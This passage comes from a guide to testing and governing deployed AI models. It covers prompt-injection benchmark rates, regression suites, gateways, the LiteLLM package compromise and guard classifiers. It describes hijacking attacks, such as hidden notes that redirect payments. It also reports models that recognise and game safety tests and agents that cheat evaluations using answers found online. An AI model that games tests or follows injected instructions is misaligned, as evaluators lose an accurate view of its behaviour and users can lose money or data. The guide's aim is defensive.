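Transfer also affects which attacks are worth using in a test. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. They could help a company test an open-weight fallback. Those closed models would get near-perfect scores, but only because the organisers selected attacks that had failed on them.

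### Later results, and why rankings change

Gray Swan has continued the competition, with 2026 rounds in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models have also been tested on Gray Swan's hijacking benchmark, a fixed test that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes results from July in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company. For OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

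OpenAI's own tests ranked those three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A buyer who wanted the most resistant GPT-5.6 model would choose Luna based on OpenAI's tests but Sol based on the other test.

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, compared its own model Beam with ten others in a single harness. It used two sets of office-style tasks, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, and one fixed attack in which a hidden message posed as the user. It then repeated the tests after adding a short policy to the instructions that told the agent to treat anything its tools returned as data rather than orders. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

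| Model | Hijacked, no policy (MirrorDojo / MirrorDyn) | Hijacked, with policy | Tasks completed with no attack or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 91.8% / 81.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.8% / 81.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.8% / 85.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% / 3.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 83.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 89.7% / 63.3% |
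| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% / 4.6% | 0.3% / 2.3% | 60.8% / 21.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% / 38.6% | 5.2% / 11.6% | 75.3% / 78.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% / 45.4% | 1.1% / 4.6% | 83.5% / 76.7% |

The three Chinese models in the table did best. A defence contractor that chose gpt-oss as its fallback to avoid Chinese models would therefore have a harder hijacking problem. The policy has to be recalibrated for each model, because the same wording worked much better on Inkling than on gpt-oss, even though Inkling was easier to hijack without it. Nemotron's low rates are partly misleading, because an agent that completes few tasks also completes few of an attacker's tasks.

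A model with a low attack success rate against one fixed message may still fail against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection AI reports that a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

### The arithmetic of attack success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

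A perfect test score, meaning no successes, doesn't rule out a true success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a tester would still see no successes in 600 independent trials about 5% of the time, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zero successes in 600 trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound.

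The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. The result is impressive, but it is also consistent with attacks succeeding in one scenario out of 50.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate an attacker's chances when it uses an average rate. The table compares the formula's predictions with models' results on Gray Swan's benchmarks. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the rest from Schneier.

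| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The predictions are too high because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of all attempts succeed in 10 of 100 scenarios and none succeed in the other 90, the average success rate is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed in any scenario, when this would happen in only 10 of them. But if a company's agent works in one of those 10, an attack would probably succeed within two or three attempts, so the company should look at results by scenario as well as the average.

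The rate also depends on which attacks the tester uses. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the competition, where the count includes many failed experiments, and 4.7% in the benchmark above, which used attacks The Decoder describes as very strong.

Small differences between models may be due to chance. If attackers hijack one model in 3 of 600 trials and another in 6 of 600, the second looks twice as vulnerable, but nine successes would split at least that unevenly about half the time even if the models were equally vulnerable. The company would need more trials, or another reason to choose between them.

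### Building a company's own suite

Public tests can help a company shortlist models, but they don't cover its own documents, tools and rules. To test how a model handles those, the company needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it reruns after each change to see whether anything has become worse. The suite needs only the text and tool calls that go in and out of a model, so the same tests work on open-weight and closed models, though the results for one model don't apply to another.

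A retailer might use an AI support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. To test it, the retailer first records the exact configuration: the model version, host, compression, settings, prompt, tools and filters. The retailer then connects the agent to copies of its systems with invented customers, so no test can send real money.

The next step is to collect ordinary tasks. The retailer could take 300 past emails, remove the personal details and record the correct outcome for each, such as a £40 refund on a particular order. The set should include routine cases and awkward ones, such as a customer who gives the wrong order number. A program can check whether the agent refunded the right amount, which is more reliable than judging whether its reply sounds right.

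Policy cases test the company's rules. They work best in pairs, with a request the agent should refuse beside a similar one it should answer. For example, the agent should refuse to give a caller someone else's address but should tell customers the address on their own account. Without the harmless half of each pair, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, more than most of the open-weight models it was compared with, but it answered only 81.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

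For the hijacking cases, the retailer lists every place where an outsider can write something the agent will read, which might be the email itself, an attachment, a product review and the delivery note on an order. It then lists what an attacker might want, such as a refund to the wrong account or a copy of a customer's record. NIST describes the hijacking scenario as the basic unit of such tests. AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich, includes examples set in an office, a travel agency, a chat service and a bank. Four places, five attacker goals and ten attacks for each combination make 200 cases. Running each case three times gives 600 trials, although repeating a case reveals less than trying a new one.

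The retailer should set pass marks before it sees any results, or staff may be tempted to lower them for a cheap model. Its marks might look like this:

| Part of the suite | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 300 | No more than 5 percentage points below the current model |
| Requests to refuse | 100 | At least 95 refused |
| Similar harmless requests | 100 | No more than 5 refused |
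| Hijacking that moves money or reveals data | 200, three times each | No successes |

The 5-point margin allows for chance, since two models that each complete 90% of such tasks in the long run could easily differ by nearly 5 points on 300 of them. A smaller margin would require more test cases. The passing threshold could be less strict for attacks that do less damage, such as adding an advertisement to a reply, than for attacks that move money.

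The company also needs to measure how well the agent does its ordinary work while under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a 40-task benchmark, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of attempts, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The retailer's agent might refuse to send a thief money and still leave the genuine customer without an answer.

### Grading and reading the results

Some answers need judgement, and many companies use another model as the judge. The choice of judge changes the score. INFUSE counted 19.6% of attacks as successful when a model judged them and 15.4% when it used fixed rules. A company therefore has to use the same judge for every model it compares, and if it replaces the judge, it should grade the old answers again. It should also check the judge against people. Reflection AI collected three human labels for each of 600 answers and found that its judge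 agreed with the majority 91.5% of the time.

Someone should read a sample of the transcripts, including successful ones. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) discusses agents that pass tests by unintended means. According to NIST, evaluators using a set of 40 hacking puzzles found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle with an answer it had found online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The retailer's agent might similarly find the expected refund in a leftover test file. It would then get an excellent score without having shown that it could work out a refund.

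It also helps to hide perhaps a quarter of the test cases from the people who write the prompts. If they adjust a prompt until it passes every case they can see, only the hidden cases will show whether the agent has improved more generally.

### When to run the suite again

The retailer should rerun the whole suite whenever it changes the model, host, compression or prompt. Moving identical weights to another host can change the results, as when gpt-oss scored 93% on some hosts and 80% on another. Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect, as Reflection AI's one-paragraph policy had on Inkling.

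Compressing a model may have little effect on how it handles harmful requests, but a company can't assume so. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at full precision, 89.7% in an 8-bit version and 88.5% in a smaller one. The developer made both compressed versions and tested them on its own suite. Another model, compressed by an unknown volunteer, could behave differently.

The company should also rerun the suite when it adds tools or filters, because they change what an attacker can reach and what the agent reads. For closed models, it should run a small sample of the suite every day, since the vendor can change its filters without changing the model's name. Fifty harmless requests would be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 20%, but not from 2% to 4%.

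Running the retailer's full suite once takes 1,100 agent runs. If each run made ten requests, each the average size of an agent request on OpenRouter, the suite would use about 950 million tokens. That would cost roughly $670 at the average closed-model price implied by Menlo's figures. Many companies could afford to run the suite after every change. Writing good test cases and reading the failures would probably cost more.

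### Where results fail to carry over

A model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that alter the details of a user's task instead of replacing it. For example, a hidden note might change which account a payment goes to. These attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.0% for attacks on the same model in the Gray Swan competition. They also succeeded more often against the closed Claude Sonnet 4 (20.6%) than against the open-weight GLM-5 (12.9%), so a deployer can't assume every closed model is safer.

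Results from single-message tests may not apply to long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, found that the models ranked differently under single-message and multi-message attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, but the retailer can easily check this itself by adding cases in which a customer returns five times with slightly different requests.

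Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for instance, described one scenario as probably fictional. A company can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, dates and documents, and can compare the results with a sample of real traffic to look for differences in behaviour.

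No suite can include attacks that nobody has invented yet. One assistant withstood 6,000 public attempts to hijack it (Willison, 2026). By the rule above, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%, but only for attempts like those 6,000. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and he would not deploy an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. For the retailer, that could mean having a person approve large refunds, even if the agent passed every test.

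## A shared gateway between applications and models

Test results only help if a company's applications use the models that passed. A company can enforce this by sending every model request through a gateway. A gateway works on the text going into and out of a model, so it doesn't need the model's weights and can treat closed services and self-hosted models in much the same way. LiteLLM is a free gateway that companies can run on their own servers instead of buying the service from a firm such as Vercel or OpenRouter.

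### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise a discharge letter for the patient's family doctor. The assistant has no key to any model, so it sends the letter to the hospital's gateway. The gateway first identifies the clerk by their hospital account and the assistant by a key that works only at the gateway. It needs both identities because the clerk may be allowed to use patient records in this assistant but not in the tool that drafts job advertisements.

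Next, the gateway checks which models may receive the data. The hospital has labelled everything from this assistant as health records, whatever each message contains. Labelling by application is crude, but it doesn't depend on software recognising every record. Scanning messages is still useful as a second check, for example when someone pastes a letter into a tool meant for public text.

The gateway then masks details the model doesn't need. It replaces the patient's name with a placeholder such as PATIENT-1, keeps the original, and puts it back into the answer. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026), who works for the data company Confluent, says small, purpose-built models can often do narrow jobs, such as detecting personal information, better and more cheaply than large ones.

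Even an accurate masker will leave identifying details in some letters. If it finds 98% of such details, it will catch all ten in a letter that contains ten only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A rare illness and the name of a village can also together identify someone whose name is hidden. Masking is therefore a poor reason to relax the rule about where records may go.

The gateway now chooses a model from the permitted list, using price, availability or the hospital's test results for this task. It translates the request into the format that model's host uses and sends it. When the answer comes back, the gateway converts any error or refusal into the hospital's standard terms and restores the patient's name. It can also run the answer through a guard model, a classifier that checks text against a written policy. Many services send answers a few words at a time, so a gateway that checks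 the whole answer has to hold it back until it is complete.

Finally, the gateway logs the request and charges it to the department's budget. It can calculate the exact cost only after the model has answered, so a simple spending limit can fail. Suppose a department has $1 left and 50 requests arrive at once, each costing up to 10 cents. A gateway that checks only past spending will allow them all, and the department may overspend by up to $4. The gateway can prevent this by reserving each request's maximum cost in advance and refunding the unused amount.

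The gateway adds delay, but usually much less than the model does. LiteLLM's developers have advertised a delay of no more than 8 milliseconds for 95% of requests, which would add about 0.4 seconds to an agent job with 50 model calls. This is the vendor's own figure, and masking or a guard model would add more. The hospital can measure its own delay by sending the same requests with and without the gateway.

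### A policy for health records

The hospital's rule about data could be as short as this:

| Data in the request | Models the gateway may use | If none is available |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | gpt-oss-120b on the hospital's own servers | Return an error |
| Public text, such as leaflets and web pages | Any approved model | Try the next approved model |
| Anything without a label | Same as health records | Return an error |

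Falconer writes that in healthcare, sending data to an outside service is often not an option. Some hospitals have agreements that allow it, so a real policy might permit a cloud service too. The policy names the host as well as the model because running gpt-oss-120b on another company's servers would send that company the records, just as using a closed service would.

The last column is needed because a general rule to "try the next model" would send patient records outside the hospital whenever its own servers went down.

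For agents, the gateway also has to apply the strictest label so far to the rest of the conversation, because agents resend earlier material. An agent might start with a public leaflet and open a patient's record at its tenth step, and each later request may then contain the record.

### What gets lost in translation

Identity, routing rules, quotas and logs can be uniform because they are mostly under the hospital's control. Translation is harder because some vendors offer features that others lack or design differently.

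Some differences between vendors are only in format. OpenAI's chat interface returns the details of a tool call as a text string, while Anthropic's returns a structured object. A gateway can convert between them, but a conversion error could make an agent call the wrong tool or none.

Safety settings are more troublesome. If an application asks for Gemini's strictest blocking threshold but the request goes to a model with no such setting, the gateway can either return an error or drop the setting and continue. LiteLLM has an option to drop unsupported settings, which is convenient for those that affect only style. For a safety setting, an error is better, because the application would otherwise run without a protection its developers thought they had turned on.

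A gateway can also lose a model's reasoning. Anthropic's interface has attached signatures to the reasoning and required software to return it unchanged while the model is using tools. A gateway that keeps only the final text would not meet this requirement.

When caching fails, the only sign may be a higher bill. Some vendors discount cached text only if the request contains a marker, which a request format shared across vendors may omit. Suppose an agent resends 80,000 tokens in each of 50 requests, for a total of 4 million. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, losing the cache makes those tokens cost nearly ten times as much. Masking can cause the same problem, because caches usually need the beginning of the text to match exactly. The match fails if masking labels the same patient PATIENT-1 in one request and PATIENT-7 in the next.

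The safest design is a common format for the features all models share, plus a separate section for vendor-specific settings that the gateway passes on unchanged. An application that uses the separate section is tied to one vendor for those features, but its developers can see where those dependencies are.

| Gateway function | When the model changes | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying users and applications | Carries over unchanged | Nothing |
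| Rules on where data may go | Carries over unchanged | Add the new model and host to the right list |
| Masking | Carries over after recalibration | Check that the model copies placeholders correctly |
| Choosing the best permitted model | Carries over after recalibration | Rerun the test suite |
| Common log fields | Carries over unchanged | Check that the adapter fills them in correctly |
| Spending limits | Carries over after recalibration | Enter new prices, and reset token limits because models split text differently |
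| Translation into a vendor's format | Does not carry over to a different format | Write or install another adapter |
| Vendor-specific safety, reasoning and cache settings | Does not carry over | Find a substitute or accept the loss |

### A common format for logs

Companies don't have to invent their own log format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software records its activity, has published conventions for generative AI. They give standard names to facts about each model call, so that one search can cover every vendor. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model. (A span is a timed record of one operation, and a trace links the spans that belong to one job.)

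The conventions are widely usable but unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release from the new repository as of 21 August. The monitoring company Datadog accepts logs that follow version 1.37 or later of the conventions. In October, Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). The feature covers agents that Anthropic runs for its customers. These agents' individual steps may never pass through a customer's own gateway.

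Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing logging tools not to switch to the new names by default, so a hospital with old and new applications may need to search for both names to avoid missing evidence.

Suppose the hospital learns that a patient's letter has reached an outside vendor. Its investigators would need to answer these questions:

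| Question | Field in OpenTelemetry's conventions | Is it recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did the application request? | gen_ai.request.model | Yes, if available |
| Which model answered? | gen_ai.response.model | Recommended |
| Which server handled the request? | server.address | Recommended |
| Which conversation did it belong to? | gen_ai.conversation.id | Yes, if available |
| What did the request and answer say? | gen_ai.input.messages and gen_ai.output.messages | Only if someone turns it on |
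| Which tools could the model use? | gen_ai.tool.definitions | Only if someone turns it on |
| Who sent it, from which application, and with which data label? | None in the list for model calls | The company has to add it |
| Which version of the policy allowed it? | None in the list for model calls | The company has to add it |

If the requested model was the hospital's gpt-oss-120b and the answering model was Claude, the gateway's switching rule is the likely cause. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not name the real provider, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. A logging tool might record "openai" for a letter processed entirely inside the hospital, so the server's address is better evidence.

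The conventions also fix the token-counting problem described earlier, in which adding up vendors' totals undercounts traffic to Claude. They recommend including cached tokens in the input total for every vendor, and Greptime notes that version 1.40 added a guide to calculating Anthropic's total. However, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that writing the code to fit the conventions to each new software framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

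Whether to record the full text is a harder decision. Without the text, the hospital may be able to prove that a request went to the wrong place but not whose letter it contained, yet recording it turns the log into another store of health records. One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store that few people can open and put only a reference to it in the ordinary log.

### Requests that never reach the gateway

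A gateway can control only the requests that pass through it. When a product has a built-in model, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, requests usually go from the product vendor's servers to the model without passing through the customer's network. If most of companies' AI uses come from products they buy, as Menlo estimated, a gateway may miss more uses than it covers. Some products let customers supply their own model connection, which can point to the gateway. For other products, the company's only controls are the product's settings and the contract.

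Employees can also open a chatbot with a personal account. The company can block the website on its own network and computers, but not on an employee's personal phone. Providing an approved chatbot that works well probably prevents more of this use than blocking does.

Developers may call a vendor directly because it is quicker or because the gateway doesn't yet support a new feature. The company can make this difficult by keeping the vendor keys inside the gateway and blocking other connections to the vendors' servers. For a cloud marketplace such as Bedrock, the company also has to restrict who can call models from its cloud accounts. If the gateway's team takes weeks to add each new model, developers will have a good reason to bypass the gateway.

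A gateway may not record everything an agent does on a laptop. A company can set many programming agents to send their model requests through its gateway, and can lock that setting on computers it manages. But the agent runs its commands on the laptop. If it deletes a folder, the gateway may have no record of the deletion until the agent reports the result in its next request. A small open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b can also run entirely on the laptop, in which case requests to it don't pass through the gateway.

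The company can estimate how much traffic on its vendor accounts bypasses the gateway by comparing the gateway's logs with the vendors' bills. If a vendor charges for 500 million tokens in a month and the gateway recorded 430 million, then 14% of the tokens bypassed it, assuming both count tokens the same way. The comparison can't detect use of personal accounts, models built into other software or models running on laptops, so a 100% match doesn't mean full coverage.

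### Attacks on the gateway

A gateway holds the keys to every vendor and may see every prompt, so it is an attractive target. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

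The research company FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the attack to PyPI. In one of the two versions, it found a type of file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so a program could set it off without using LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer time fits the download count better, since 40 minutes at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only about 68,000 downloads of all versions combined. The number of affected companies is probably far lower than 119,000, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

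PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Companies that had fixed, or "pinned", an earlier version were safe unless they upgraded that day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package that pins its components, were also safe. PyPI recommends pinning with hashes and setting installation tools to ignore releases less than about three days old, though a three-hour wait would have been enough in this case.

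Six weeks later, LiteLLM users faced a flaw in how the gateway checked keys. It let outsiders without a valid key read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The gateway's database held the credentials for the vendors' services. CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, a warning from Uganda's computer emergency team, reports that attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure.

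The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as a safe version to pin in March, and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the attack. A company that followed LiteLLM's March advice and did not update its gateway afterward was exposed in May. A strict three-day wait would also have delayed the fix until after the first attacks. PyPI therefore advises companies to scan for known flaws as well, so that urgent security updates can skip the wait.

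A company can also limit what a thief would gain. It can keep the gateway's database off the public internet, store the text of prompts elsewhere, and give each vendor key a spending cap. It should also practise replacing all the keys in an afternoon.

Gateways also fail without an attack, and an outage makes every model unreachable, including the fallback models. Running two copies helps, as long as a faulty update doesn't reach both at once. Some companies keep an emergency route around the gateway, but for the hospital that route would have to lead only to its own model.

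### Who owns the intermediaries

When an organization buys a gateway as a service, the provider handles security updates but also sees the traffic and has its own interests. OpenRouter, one such provider, offers more than 400 models and handles over 10 trillion tokens a day. In August 2026 it agreed to be bought by the payments company Stripe and expected the sale to close within weeks. Investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion only months earlier (Fortune, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, 2026).

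*Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the purchase as a bet that the lasting money in AI is in metering and billing. A company that earns money this way has little reason to encourage customers to host models themselves, because it would have nothing to meter. OpenRouter (2026) promised that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". The promise may well be sincere, but customers can't see all the reasons behind a routing decision. They can, however, restrict which hosts serve their requests and check their logs to see which ones did.

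Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face raises similar questions about where companies find models. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) put the price at $12.93 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model developer and would not require Nvidia's chips.

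Huang also wrote that Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. Nvidia will therefore own the site where it competes with other suppliers. It could favour its own models in search results, or make the site's tools run best on its own chips, without breaking either promise outright. There is no sign yet that it plans to. But an analyst whom Gillin quotes says that Hugging Face is the practical way for most companies to get an open-weight model, so even a small preference could affect many choices.

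A company can replace Hugging Face as a source of models more easily than it can replace a gateway it uses every day. It can keep using any weights it has saved, whoever owns the site. But if it buys all its models through one OpenRouter account, it would have to open accounts with other vendors or hosts before it could leave. It can make leaving easier by keeping its routing rules in its own files, copying its logs to its own storage, and holding direct contracts with the two or three vendors it uses most.

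## Classifiers that check what goes in and comes out

A gateway can pass every request and answer through a guard model, whichever model writes the answers. For example, a pharmacy chain might use an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. Its model probably refuses to help someone forge a prescription, but how reliably it refuses may change whenever the chain changes models. A guard model gives the chain a check of its own and, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes, doesn't modify the model it checks.

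### From text to a decision

A guard model reads a message, applies a policy and returns a label. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard from Meta, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any kinds of harm it found. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a deployer can also get a score from the probability that the model's answer starts with "unsafe".

Before writing a word, a language model gives each candidate a raw number. If "unsafe" gets a and "safe" gets b, the score for "unsafe" is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With a = 2 and b = 0, that is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. A threshold of 0.8 would block this message, but 0.9 would let it through.

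A guard model's score looks like the probability that a message is harmful, but it is a poor estimate of it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even for the best model, confidence differed from accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on average. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that 95 in 100 such messages are harmful, and the deployer has to choose a threshold by counting errors on real messages.

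A deployer can also set two thresholds. The pharmacy might block messages that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a pharmacist, and let the rest through. If the only problem is a detail such as another patient's name, software can redact it and send the rest of the answer. To do that, the classifier has to find the exact words, not just label the whole message.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the classifier fails. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system that checks programmers' prompts for passwords and confidential data. It blocks a prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds or returns unreadable output. Half the checks took less than 0.7 seconds, but one in 20 took more than 2.4 seconds, a delay that a customer would notice.

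One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can reduce the wait by checking an answer word by word as the main model writes it, so the service can stop the answer partway through. The other version adds a third label, "controversial", according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A children's homework service could treat controversial text as unsafe, and a newspaper archive could let it through.

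### Fixed categories or a written policy

Llama Guard's developers chose its categories when they trained it. Version 3 has 14, and version 4 also checks images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The pharmacy could use these categories from the first day to catch threats or hate speech. But the specialised advice category covers medical advice in general, so the guard might flag answers that the assistant is meant to give.

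A policy-reading guard takes its rules from the deployer each time it runs. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guards of this kind that OpenAI released in October 2025. The pharmacy could write "Do not recommend more than the dose on the label" and change the rule the next day without retraining anything. IBM's Granite Guardian has built-in categories and lets the deployer add more, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

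Developers seem to be putting more effort into the second approach. Ollama, a service for downloading and running open-weight models, lists results for Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, and for version 3.3. From the old version to the new, F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms, fell slightly from 0.81 to 0.79 on general safety tests. On a test of whether an answer met several written requirements, the score rose from 0.458 to 0.844, where guessing would get about 0.5.

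These models still struggle to apply written policies accurately. In a test of several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better on complex tasks, but few companies have that many examples of people breaking the company's rules.

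Exceptions cause much of the difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with written policies and asked which rules each conversation broke. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of rules.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
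| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 rules in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This is a strict test, because a guard that found five of six broken rules would fail it but still have blocked the answer. The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% matters more, and most of that drop disappeared when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and included the exceptions that applied to it. The pharmacy could do the same with its most important rules, although checking 29 rules separately takes 29 calls to the guard.

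A policy written for one guard model can be used on another, but its error rates don't carry over. Park and colleagues wrote a 106-line policy and ran it unchanged on four models, using 927 prompts that none of the models had seen.

| Model reading the policy | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
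| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4–96.5% for all four models, but that range leaves out Llama. The team refined the policy using gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so the other three might have done better with wording adjusted to them. When the researchers put the same content into JSON, a format meant for software, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.7%.

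### Why most alerts are false

In that test, 355 of the 372 prompts that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b stopped were sensitive. But about 40% of the test prompts were sensitive, and harmful requests are usually much rarer in real traffic.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A guard that detects 95% of harmful requests catches 950. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, it raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or about 8.7%, are for harmful requests.

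If r is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is rd / (rd + (1 − r)f). When r is tiny, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alerts only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Now suppose the pharmacy changes the model behind its assistant and uses the same guard to check the new model's answers. The new model writes bluntly about overdoses and side effects, which raises the guard's false alarm rate to 3%.

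| | 1% false alarms | 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 950 | 950 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Staff time at two minutes an alert | 365 hours | 1,031 hours |

The same guard, with the same policy and threshold, still catches 950 harmful cases. But the pharmacy now needs almost three times as many staff hours to review the alerts, or reviewers will start to skim them.

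Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. For half of the alerts to be real at 95% detection, the guard could flag only about one harmless request in 1,000. A second check is often more practical. If a slower, more careful model reads the 10,940 alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, staff receive about 1,355 alerts, of which 63% are real. Overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%. The pharmacy would have to measure the second model's error rates on actual alerts, because these include the harmless requests that the guard misclassified.

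Google uses a similar idea. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that takes very little compute, accepted its result when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the uncertain requests in between to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and sent it only about 8% of requests, although the margins of error were wide.

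### When another model writes the text

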